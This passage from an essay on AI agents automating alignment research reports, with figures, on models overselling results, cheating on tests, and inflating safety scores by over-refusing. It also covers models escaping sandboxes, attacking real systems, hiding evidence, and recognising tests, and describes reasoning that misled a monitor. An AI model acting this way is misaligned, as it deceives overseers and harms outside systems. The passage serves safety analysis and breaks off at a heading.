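The agents ran into trouble when an idea failed. The agent studying tables considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no such approach could work and spent its remaining time defending this conclusion. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, said that going from a few failed signals to "there are no signals" was a huge leap. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

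The agents could ask another AI system to review their drafts, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but mixed them with many minor ones. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also forgot instructions as the days went by, and both papers were over the page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them.

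Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subordinate agents made up or misreported a result five times, and the agent in charge noticed each time.

Two questions are far too few to tell how often agents would fail at research like this. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already spent months on their own answers, so they may have been harsh. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this view could have influenced the study. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to present a failed project as a negative finding.

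Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. The original researchers took months, but the agents did not use all the time they had, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the reasoning. To check whether the software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software. This agent found better data, but its experiments were also too small, and it produced nothing new. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

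Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. In pilot runs, they found that Opus 4.8 wrote somewhat better papers when allowed to reason at greater length, though the papers were still poor.

### Someone has to choose the measure

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both studies, but it beat experienced researchers in Chen and colleagues' study and failed in Kirgis and colleagues', so a difference in the model cannot explain the different results. The studies also differed in other ways, including the number of agents and the software, but the most obvious difference is that Chen's agents were trying to improve a trustworthy score, which they could measure within an hour or so of having an idea. This let them drop a bad idea after half an hour of training. Kirgis's agents had to judge for themselves whether the idea or the test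 was bad, and they judged poorly.

The agents therefore do well when a good score exists, but poorly when somebody has to decide what to measure. The choice of measure also matters more when agents do the research, because they search so hard for ways to raise the score. Chen and colleagues showed this by giving one team a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second one that the team had not seen, and it made the model worse on a third. Three more teams, each given a single jailbreak benchmark, also made good progress on their own benchmark and almost none on the others.

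Researchers reduced this problem in the main experiment by giving the agents several different benchmarks for each fault. They also checked by hand that each benchmark measured the fault, reading roughly 25 of its questions and 25 answers from a model. Building a good measure for something like scheming would take much longer and might be impossible. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to replace proposing and testing ideas as the main limit on alignment research.

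Anthropic hopes that the agents will eventually help with this too. If the agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train agents to judge less clear-cut work, such as whether a research project is worth doing. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to study their pilot runs and improve the agents' instructions. It made sweeping changes based on a single result, and none of them seemed to address the real problems.

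A longer experiment shows how much can depend on human foresight. Chen and colleagues had 12 agents spend a week improving an open 32-billion-parameter model's results on ten kinds of harm at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on a scale of 100, while the best acceptable one reached 22. Most of the high-scoring versions got their scores by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues had expected this and set up a check for it before the agents started. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 failed this check. Without it, the agents would have delivered a less useful model that scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable one.

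## How AI assistants go wrong

Chen and colleagues foresaw the main way their agents would inflate scores, but a hurried team would have to anticipate such problems across a whole research programme. Its assistants might make honest mistakes, oversell unfinished work, cheat to improve their scores, or deliberately sabotage the research. Any of these can leave the team believing something false, but they do different kinds of damage.

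Repeating an experiment will probably expose an AI's random slips but not its poor judgement, because every copy of the model shares that judgement. In a biology exercise, Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Claude Mythos 5.2, its November 2026 model (quoted in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). For example, the model cited papers with little bearing on the problem and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. If an alignment programme used a thousand copies with this fault, they could produce mostly minor variations and rate them all as advances.

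When an AI assistant oversells its work, the team misjudges how far the project has progressed. Suppose an assistant skips a difficult control experiment and reports the study as finished. Other assistants build on the result, and the team moves its people and chips to another problem. Close to a deadline, this could set the team back far more than running the experiment would have.

Reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without solving the problem, makes the score an unreliable measure of success. A hacked result looks better than legitimate ones, so a team that picks the top result will tend to pick a hacked one. Trying more ideas makes this worse because it gives the agents more chances to find an exploit.

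A scheming assistant can choose where to do damage, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. It could be reliable in other sciences and still undermine alignment research. Carlsmith points out that this weakens one reason for optimism, which is that companies need reliable AI in those sciences anyway and will put a lot of effort into getting it.

Only sabotage requires a hidden goal. Mistakes can come from ignorance alone, and training on work that is hard to grade can produce overselling and cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task twice and fails at the hardest step both times. In one report it admits the failure, and in the other it leaves the failure out and lists everything that went well. If the grader doesn't notice the omission, the second report scores higher, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write that way again. Over many tasks, the model acquires a habit of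 making its work look successful, without ever planning to deceive anyone.

### Greenblatt's account of working with them

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult projects, often leaving agents to run unsupervised for long periods. The models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He thinks AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially when the work is hard to check.

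In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could handle several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested code that had not changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

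In another case, several agents worked separately on raising a score, and Greenblatt had another agent combine their methods. One method scored well only because it blatantly cheated. The combining agent's summary did not make this clear, and Greenblatt wasted time on tuning the combined method before he asked about it, when the agent immediately admitted the cheating. On some kinds of very hard tasks that no program could grade, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

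The quick admissions suggest that the models were not keeping a secret. Greenblatt attributes the behaviour to a jumble of learned habits and motivated reasoning, and doubts that it is intentional sabotage. But he warns that the same flawed training could produce schemers. Companies keep a training method when the resulting models score well in training and seem to behave well in use, and a schemer would do both.

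This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt says his unusually hard and loosely defined tasks probably bring out the faults. He has heard that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less, though it is also less competent at such tasks. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to the post's tone but did not dispute any particular claim. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking when Opus 4.8 did open-ended research. The newer model may be better, or the fault may depend heavily on the task.

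Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that developers would greatly reduce the problem in work like his within a year, and a 45% chance that they would almost eliminate it. He thinks it is very likely to persist where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding it. Commercial pressure mostly fixes what customers notice, and no customer needs to know whether an argument about superintelligence is sound. He calls the future he expects "Slopolis", where highly capable AI systems do poor work that looks good in fields that are hard to check, perhaps without detecting that it is poor.

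### How often they cheat

*I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces Anthropic's published figures for how often its models tried to cheat on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| Model | Tried to cheat by default | Tried to cheat when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
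| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model. If each model did make 40 attempts, the differences in the default column could easily be chance, but the fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 probably is not. A team could therefore prevent much of this cheating by forbidding it. In Greenblatt's experience, explicit instructions often helped with the worst cheating but did not stop milder exaggeration.

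OpenAI used a different measure for GPT-5.5, which lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples, according to Bowkis and colleagues. How much this would mislead a team depends on how often its assistants fail. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant falsely claims success in 29% of its failures and reports all its real successes. If it fails at 20 tasks out of 100, about 7% of its reported successes are false. If it fails at 60, about 30% are. The team's records are therefore least reliable on its hardest problems, even if the assistant is no more likely to lie about a failure there.

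Anthropic has measured how often its newer models go outside their limits to complete a task. It built more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. The sandbox was deliberately weakened, and most of the tasks required an escape. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. Anthropic greatly reduced this fault within a few model releases, as it had reduced others before.

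### What the incidents of 2026 add

METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part, apparently mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, but they exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. A research team that uses many copies of a model to check each other's work therefore cannot assume that the copies work independently.

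*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases from Anthropic's own records in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

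Researchers reran parts of this case with stronger evidence that the model's environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but largely continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A second model, used only inside the company, had originally stopped when it realised its targets were real, but it continued in most reruns. Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack.

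Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide its actions, so the incidents look much more like reward hacking than scheming. They were also rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

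Anthropic says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, which may matter more to a hurried team than the attacks themselves. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The case for optimism about alignment relies heavily on audits of this kind, and a hard research problem could easily put a model in a situation that nobody had thought to test. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing uncertainty after the incidents.

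In September, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Finding the problem before release is better than finding it afterwards, but a hurried team that shelves its best assistant also loses the speed-up it was counting on.

Anthropic has since added impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model up to then on these expanded tests.

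### Models that recognise tests

Better scores are less reassuring if models increasingly detect that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, flagged possible tests in their output more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor did but could often tell them from real use without saying so. Anthropic therefore also looks inside its models for signs that they are treating a situation as a test and that this affects what they do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts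 for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Some rough arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose a model recognises 43% of its tests, always behaves well in those, and misbehaves in 3% of the tests overall. If the tests it recognises are otherwise typical, its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing is about 5%, which would still be a great improvement on 39%. But if it would have misbehaved in every test it recognised, the true rate is 46%. The truth is probably much nearer 5%, but the audit scores alone cannot show this. Leike's judgement that test recognition had only a small effect was about the models of 2025.

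### When the written reasoning tells less

Chain of thought was supposed to help with this problem by letting people read why a model behaved as it did, but Anthropic's incidents show that people can read too much into it. In July the company said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

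There were several reasons to doubt Mythos 5's written account of its reasoning. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when researchers showed them the same computer outputs without the preceding history. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Probes of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less confident than it sounded. An automated monitor that read the chain of thought would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated.

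Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a similar, earlier case. An early version of Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file that was off limits, then removed the evidence and called this innocent tidying. Probes of its internal activity indicated that it was trying to avoid detection. Anthropic was still fairly confident that the model was only trying to complete its task by unwanted means. A model can evidently hide something without a long-term plan, so concealment does not prove scheming either.

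If a model's reasoning partly rationalizes what it was going to do anyway, researchers following the strategy in *AI 2027* may reward better rationalizations. They also lose their easiest way to tell mistakes from sabotage. Treating every error as possible sabotage would be very slow. Probes of internal activity were useful here but gave only weak evidence.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that Anthropic's evaluator models mostly come from the same family as the model they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

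Current models do much of their reasoning in words and have no shared memory that people cannot read. Greenblatt counts both among the reasons why scheming is less likely for now. He expects developers to give up at least one of these advantages before AI fully automates AI research, and says he would then worry much more about scheming.

### Whether a watched assistant is still useful

Some researchers hope to get good work from an assistant they cannot trust, as OpenBrain does with Safer-1. Carlsmith lists this as one way to automate alignment research despite the danger of scheming, but he finds it "quite scary" and thinks it probably requires strong methods for judging the work itself.

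Some evidence suggests that monitoring AI assistants helps. When Anthropic tested its newer safeguards on the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Chen and colleagues obtained useful methods from agents that sometimes cheated. Greenblatt got useful work from Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by using instructions and AI reviewers designed for their particular faults. He estimates that in his worst cases these measures solved one problem about 80% of the way and a related one about 50%. But they also slowed the work, added bloat and relied on his judgement about what was going wrong.

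Safeguards have mostly succeeded against harmful actions, which a team can block when they happen. When an assistant suggests a dull experiment or withholds an idea, there is no harmful action to block, so monitoring can make a misaligned assistant much safer without making it much better at alignment research.

Monitoring an AI assistant doesn't remove the risks of using a more capable model. If an assistant puts only part of its ability into safety work, the team needs a more capable one to get the same help. Greenblatt notes that the chance of scheming, and the damage it could do, depend mostly on the model's underlying ability. A team could therefore take on the risks of a very capable system while getting only the work of a mediocre one. A monitored assistant is probably still worth using on tasks where a trustworthy score or a formal proof can show whether it succeeded. For more philosophical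 work, there is little evidence that monitoring is enough.

### When a team could rely on an AI's judgement

Bowkis and colleagues outline a handover plan, inspired by earlier ones from Joshua Clymer, Carlsmith and Leike, that requires much more than a first agent that is not scheming. The team hands over the main responsibility only when its agents outperform people at every relevant alignment task. The safety assessment must also show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that dangers given a 5% probability turn out to be real about 5% of the time.

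Carlsmith suggests that a team could gain confidence by studying how a model's behaviour on work people can check carries over to work they can't. He thinks such experiments could be very informative, provided the model isn't deliberately distorting the results. Greenblatt stresses that the systems must do very good work on confusing, open-ended problems, including decisions about what to research and how far to trust their successors. He expects developers to need new tests for this, which will be hard to build.

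Current models do not meet these conditions, though they come closer to meeting some than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 calls the model "far from substituting" for the company's research staff. Mythos 5.2 is stronger. According to Zvi, METR reported that it solves a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research.

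The evidence about scheming is fairly encouraging, since neither Anthropic's investigation nor Greenblatt's experience points to a lasting hidden goal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere but has gone unnoticed, though it also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's calibration is a weaker point, because the company had to raise its risk estimate after incidents that its audits had not predicted.

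*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argues that current alignment is not good enough for AI to take over the research. It says the field needs reliable ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, obedience to instructions and monitoring, including for large groups of agents, and that one clever idea will not provide them.

A team under pressure might still hand alignment research over to imperfect AI assistants, since people can check only some of it. Greenblatt thinks aligning vastly superhuman systems will take huge amounts of new research that people cannot effectively judge.

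## Whether people can catch the errors

A team can get by with AI assistants it doesn't trust if it can reliably tell their good research from their bad. Many people who couldn't find a mathematical proof can follow one and notice a gap in it. Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research is likewise easier to check than to produce.

### Checking and producing

Christiano disputes the claim that people could not check an AI system's contributions to alignment research, which he considers probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

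Leike argued at greater length the same year, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, that checking work is generally easier than producing it. For many mathematical puzzles, a computer can check an answer quickly but, as far as anyone knows, can't find one quickly. Shoppers can compare two phones without being able to build either. His most relevant example is the machine learning conference NeurIPS, where a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. Even so, when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

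That figure is less impressive when compared with chance. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by both rejecting a paper. Two committees can also agree because they share the same mistaken idea of a good paper. The actual committees agreed much more often on outstanding work, with 94% agreement to accept the papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight.

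Leike also describes cases where checking is harder. For example, it is easier to write your signature than to judge whether a given squiggle is yours. He worries more about deliberate deception. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness for later use, in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. If the team was also afraid to run the code, it might find rewriting it from scratch easier than searching it for flaws.

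The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks work is usually hard to check. He writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would usually find flaws he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. He and Christiano once debated portable air conditioners with a single hose. These blow hot air out of the window, which draws warm air in from outside, and buyers who don't know this can't take it into account. Careful people can disagree about whether an air conditioner is any good, and they will probably find an alignment method harder to judge.

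In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth argues that people who delegate a task often don't know what to look for. He illustrates this with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the client see why this is impossible. A less helpful expert might just draw something the client likes.

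One commenter on Wentworth's post replies that buyers need a good enough product, not the best possible one, and that civilisation depends on people relying on work they could not do themselves. This seems right about kettles, because a bad kettle does little harm. Another commenter describes a case closer to alignment. A hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does, and the product fails at launch. Even then, a worker who built one connector can't tell whether it was at fault without a large and costly investigation.

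Yudkowsky and Wentworth share a worry that *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* sums up as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI help because they don't know how to make powerful AI safe. If they score the AI's research by their own opinions, the AI may learn to repeat them. Yudkowsky has compared this to an essay contest on AI risk whose judges always give the prize to whoever reassures them most. An AI trained on the judges' decisions would learn to be reassuring. As a real example of a question that people judge badly, the post cites a 2021 disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how suddenly AI would take off, in which onlookers could not tell who was right.

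### How long the check lasts

In a discussion on the forum copy of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter asks readers to imagine that 2^200 possible proposals would look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of them would work. A system that picked at random from the promising ones would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being right. Another commenter replies that, by this argument, human researchers would fail too, since they also face far more persuasive ideas than true ones. Humans do better than chance because they are trying to find the truth. An AI's chance of being right therefore depends heavily on whether it is trying to be right or only to look right.

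The second commenter adds that if the evaluation is short, fooling the reviewers is obviously easier than doing good work. If the evaluation is long and well-informed critics look for flaws, good work soon becomes the easier way to pass. This is a problem for a hurried team, which will be tempted to keep its evaluations short.

Another participant in the discussion brings up AES, a widely used encryption method. Designing it may have taken only about a tenth as much effort as learning how to recognise a good encryption method. If alignment is similar, checking alignment work could become much easier than producing it, but only after researchers have done most of the hard work of learning how to check it.

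Leike, replying in the same discussion, thinks it is unlikely that people can reject every bad alignment proposal by themselves. He is fairly optimistic about a weaker version of his claim, in which people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. His hope therefore depends on the quality of the assistance, and the assistants come from the same developer as the systems whose work they help to judge.

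A competent person can usually check a mistake that an AI reviewer points out in an experiment, but has nothing specific to check if the reviewer reports that it found nothing wrong. Alignment research needs confirmation that there are no flaws before a team can deploy anything.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues ask whether people can check particular tasks, rather than whether they can check work in general. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people readily recognise a picture of a bus, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The problem is hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement errs in a consistent direction.

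| Kind of task | Example | Can people judge the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Proving a theorem, or writing the code for an experiment | Yes, against clear criteria |
| Fuzzy but easy to supervise | Deciding whether a picture shows a bus | Yes, even if they can't explain how |
| Hard to supervise | Deciding what a test on a small model implies about a powerful one | Not reliably |

A consistent error is much worse than a random one because asking more people doesn't remove it. The majority of ten reviewers will usually be right if their mistakes are unrelated, but all ten will be wrong if they have learned the same wrong idea. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the substance that 19th-century physicists thought carried light waves. They widely accepted it without good evidence, and physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887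 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

Three hard-to-supervise tasks are especially important in alignment. The first is judging how much honesty tests and other proxies reveal about a powerful system. The second is combining many such results into one safety assessment. The third is deciding which lines of research deserve more people and chips, and whether the whole programme has missed something.

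Even if people delegate only the crisp work to AI, the AI will make some of these judgements. Suppose agents run automated attacks on a model to find its faults, and people write the conclusions. The agents still decide which kinds of misbehaviour to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret a strange transcript and what to put in the report. Each choice may be small, but together they determine what evidence people have when they write the conclusions.

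### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-made research may be harder to find.

When people train an AI by rewarding research that looks correct to them, they remove the mistakes they notice and leave the rest. Suppose an assistant starts out making 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and training removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones. The work is now much better, with 28 errors instead of 100. But reviewers who can find only obvious errors now catch 29% of all errors, down from 80%. The team sees the number of known errors fall by 90% and could easily conclude that hardly any remain. The number of subtle errors stays the same in this example, but it would grow if they made the research more persuasive, because training would then reward them.

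AI systems also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. The badly named test file described earlier is a simple example. A subtler problem is that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small clues in its style, so a model being tested might work out that another AI wrote the test, even if no file name revealed this. A human reviewer would not know which clues to remove.

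AI research is also more likely to repeat the same mistake across many papers, because copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots. Human scientists share some blind spots too, but probably fewer, since they went to different schools and learned from different people.

A safety assessment that draws on thousands of AI-written papers also has many more possible connections among its sources than one that draws on a few dozen, so there are more places where a shared mistake could go unnoticed.

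Finally, the solution for aligning a superintelligence might rest on arguments that no person can follow. These could involve unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that an AI learned from more data than anyone could read. A team that only needs to align the next, slightly more capable system may not face this problem at first, but it will if the bootstrapping continues.

These are arguments rather than measurements. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI-made research could contain more errors than human research after people have reviewed it, and they don't report a comparison. AI researchers are also easier to check in some ways. Unlike with a human scientist, a team can read their logs, rerun them from the same starting point with one thing changed, and question a copy that doesn't know what the others answered. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 this way. These checks help less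 when every copy makes the same mistake than when the mistake varies from run to run.

### What hurry does to reviewers

People under pressure tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Bowkis and colleagues expect the amount of AI research to create such pressure.

Suppose a team has 30 reviewers who each work 40 hours a week, and a proper review takes the 12 hours a NeurIPS paper gets. The team can review 100 papers a week. If its agents write 1,000 papers a week, reviewers can spend only 72 minutes on each. Suppose also that one paper in ten has a serious flaw, and that a proper review catches 80% of these flaws while a 72-minute review catches 40%.

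| Papers a week | Time for each | Seriously flawed | Flaws that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 hours | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 72 minutes | 100 | 60 |

Ten times as much research has brought thirty times as many hidden flaws. The team could instead review 100 papers properly and ignore the other 900, but it would lose most of the speed that the agents were supposed to provide. Something like reviewing every paper less carefully has already happened in ordinary software, where human review at one company shrank as AI-assisted output grew. A flaw in a method that the next 200 papers use also does much more damage than a flaw in the last paper, and a reviewer with a deadline may not know which papers later work will depend on.

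Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically replace a large collection of papers with a few new ones that summarize its lessons. The team would score the new papers by how well another agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the originals. People would then have far less to read and could cover everything important. But because the score rewards faithfulness to the collection, the highest-scoring papers would repeat any mistake the whole collection shares.

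### How sound results add up to a false all-clear

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if nobody made a mistake in any of the studies behind it. Suppose a team starts with even odds that its next system is safe. It then gets ten papers with favourable results, each of them three times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the team can multiply:

*odds that the system is safe = 3^10 = 59,049 to 1*.

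The remaining risk is about 1 in 59,000, and most people would deploy the system.

Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the persona selection model, a theory on which a language model learns to play many characters from its training text and further training selects among them. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the assumption is false, and that if it is, all ten papers will be favourable whether the system is safe or dangerous. Let *L* be the probability of ten favourable papers when the system is safe and the assumption is true.

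| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption true (90%) | *L* | *L*/59,049 |
| Assumption false (10%) | *L* | *L* |

The overall probability of seeing these ten papers is then:

- for a safe system, 0.9*L* + 0.1*L* = *L*;
- for a dangerous system, 0.9*L*/59,049 + 0.1*L* ≈ 0.1*L*.

Since the team began with even odds,

*risk = 0.1L / (L + 0.1L) = 1/11 ≈ 9%*.

The risk is more than 5,000 times what the team thought. Together, the ten papers give odds of 10 to 1, only slightly better than the 9 to 1 that two independent papers would give. If the agents wrote another 90 papers that relied on the same assumption, the risk would still be 9%.

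The result depends on how the papers would turn out if the assumption were false. If ten favourable papers would be only a tenth as likely as *L* when the assumption is false, getting them is evidence that it is true, and the risk falls to about 1%. A team should therefore prefer experiments that would give strange results if their assumptions were wrong.

Using different assumptions also helps. Suppose five of the papers rest on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being false. Each group of five gives odds of about 9.6 to 1, and together they give about 93 to 1, so the risk is again close to 1%. That is a ninefold improvement from the same number of papers. But it depends on the assumptions being independent, and they may not be if copies of one model chose both.

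Bowkis and colleagues trace such connections to three sources: the agents, the human reviewers with their common biases, and the shared methods and concepts of the research. Some connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same tool, but others don't show up when someone compares the papers two at a time. For example, a toss of two coins produces three facts: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing any two gives you the third. Groups of papers can depend on each other in the same way.

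Safety engineers address part of this problem by drawing a network of how claims depend on each other and attaching probabilities to the links. The network makes known dependencies hard to forget, but it can't include assumptions that nobody noticed making. A team could also ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, so that people have fewer connections to think about. But the team would then be relying on the agent's judgement of what matters, which is also hard to supervise.

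### Science progresses in spite of bad judgement

In human science, reviewers miss errors, whole fields share assumptions, and nobody reads everything, yet it still produced quantum mechanics and vaccines. If alignment researchers needed perfect judgement, human alignment research would be hopeless too. Leike similarly argues that if nobody could recognise a good solution, a person who found one couldn't convince anyone else to use it.

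A commenter under *A minimal viable product for alignment* thinks the more likely danger is that people will be too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. The history of philosophy gives this some support. Still, science is a good counterexample to the view that fallible reviewers make research worthless.

In two recent cases, alignment researchers learned they had been wrong because an observable result contradicted them. The first was Wen and colleagues' disappointing test on Claude Sonnet 4, and the second was the break-ins that Anthropic's audits had failed to predict. The mistake did limited damage in both cases, but neither case shows that anyone would have found it by reading the research more carefully.

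### Starting with what experiments can check

Carlsmith accepts that people judge some alignment research badly, and proposes automating the rest first. He sorts research by how people can check it. The easiest kind to check is research where a number measures progress, such as how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, people have to decide whether an experiment was worthwhile and how to interpret it, but they can test an interpretation by making predictions and running more experiments. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future, people can check the work only by thinking and arguing about it.

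A theory can be highly conceptual and still count as normal science in this sense. Einstein's relativity was a new way of thinking, but it made predictions that astronomers could test. Carlsmith believes that much of alignment research is normal science, and that people's record in normal science justifies being reasonably optimistic about automating it.

The next step is to use automated experimenters to improve how people check conceptual work. They could run huge numbers of tests of scalable oversight, study how a model's behaviour on easy questions carries over to hard ones, and develop tools for seeing what happens inside a model. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of research and judging the process that produced it. We trust a colleague's difficult argument partly because we have followed it and partly because we know the colleague is careful and honest. If experiments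 could show that an AI was careful and honest, people could give some weight to its philosophical arguments even when they could not fully judge them.

The experiments of 2026 support the first part of this plan. Chen and colleagues' agents did useful empirical work when they had a good metric to improve, and Wen and colleagues' agents made progress on scalable oversight, at least on small models. But normal science also includes choosing worthwhile experiments and interpreting them, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents did this badly. Nobody has yet shown that automated experiments improved people's judgement of a conceptual question in alignment.

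It would be difficult to show that a method helps people catch errors in conceptual work, because researchers would need conceptual questions with known answers. They can test the method on questions in easier subjects and hope that it also helps with alignment, but the plan then depends on this hope where checking is weakest. Carlsmith also says that even the safety assessment for a first automated alignment researcher would be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this without major conceptual advances or much AI help. If he is wrong, the team needs trustworthy conceptual work from AI before it has the system meant to provide it.

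### Training on easy tasks and hoping it carries over

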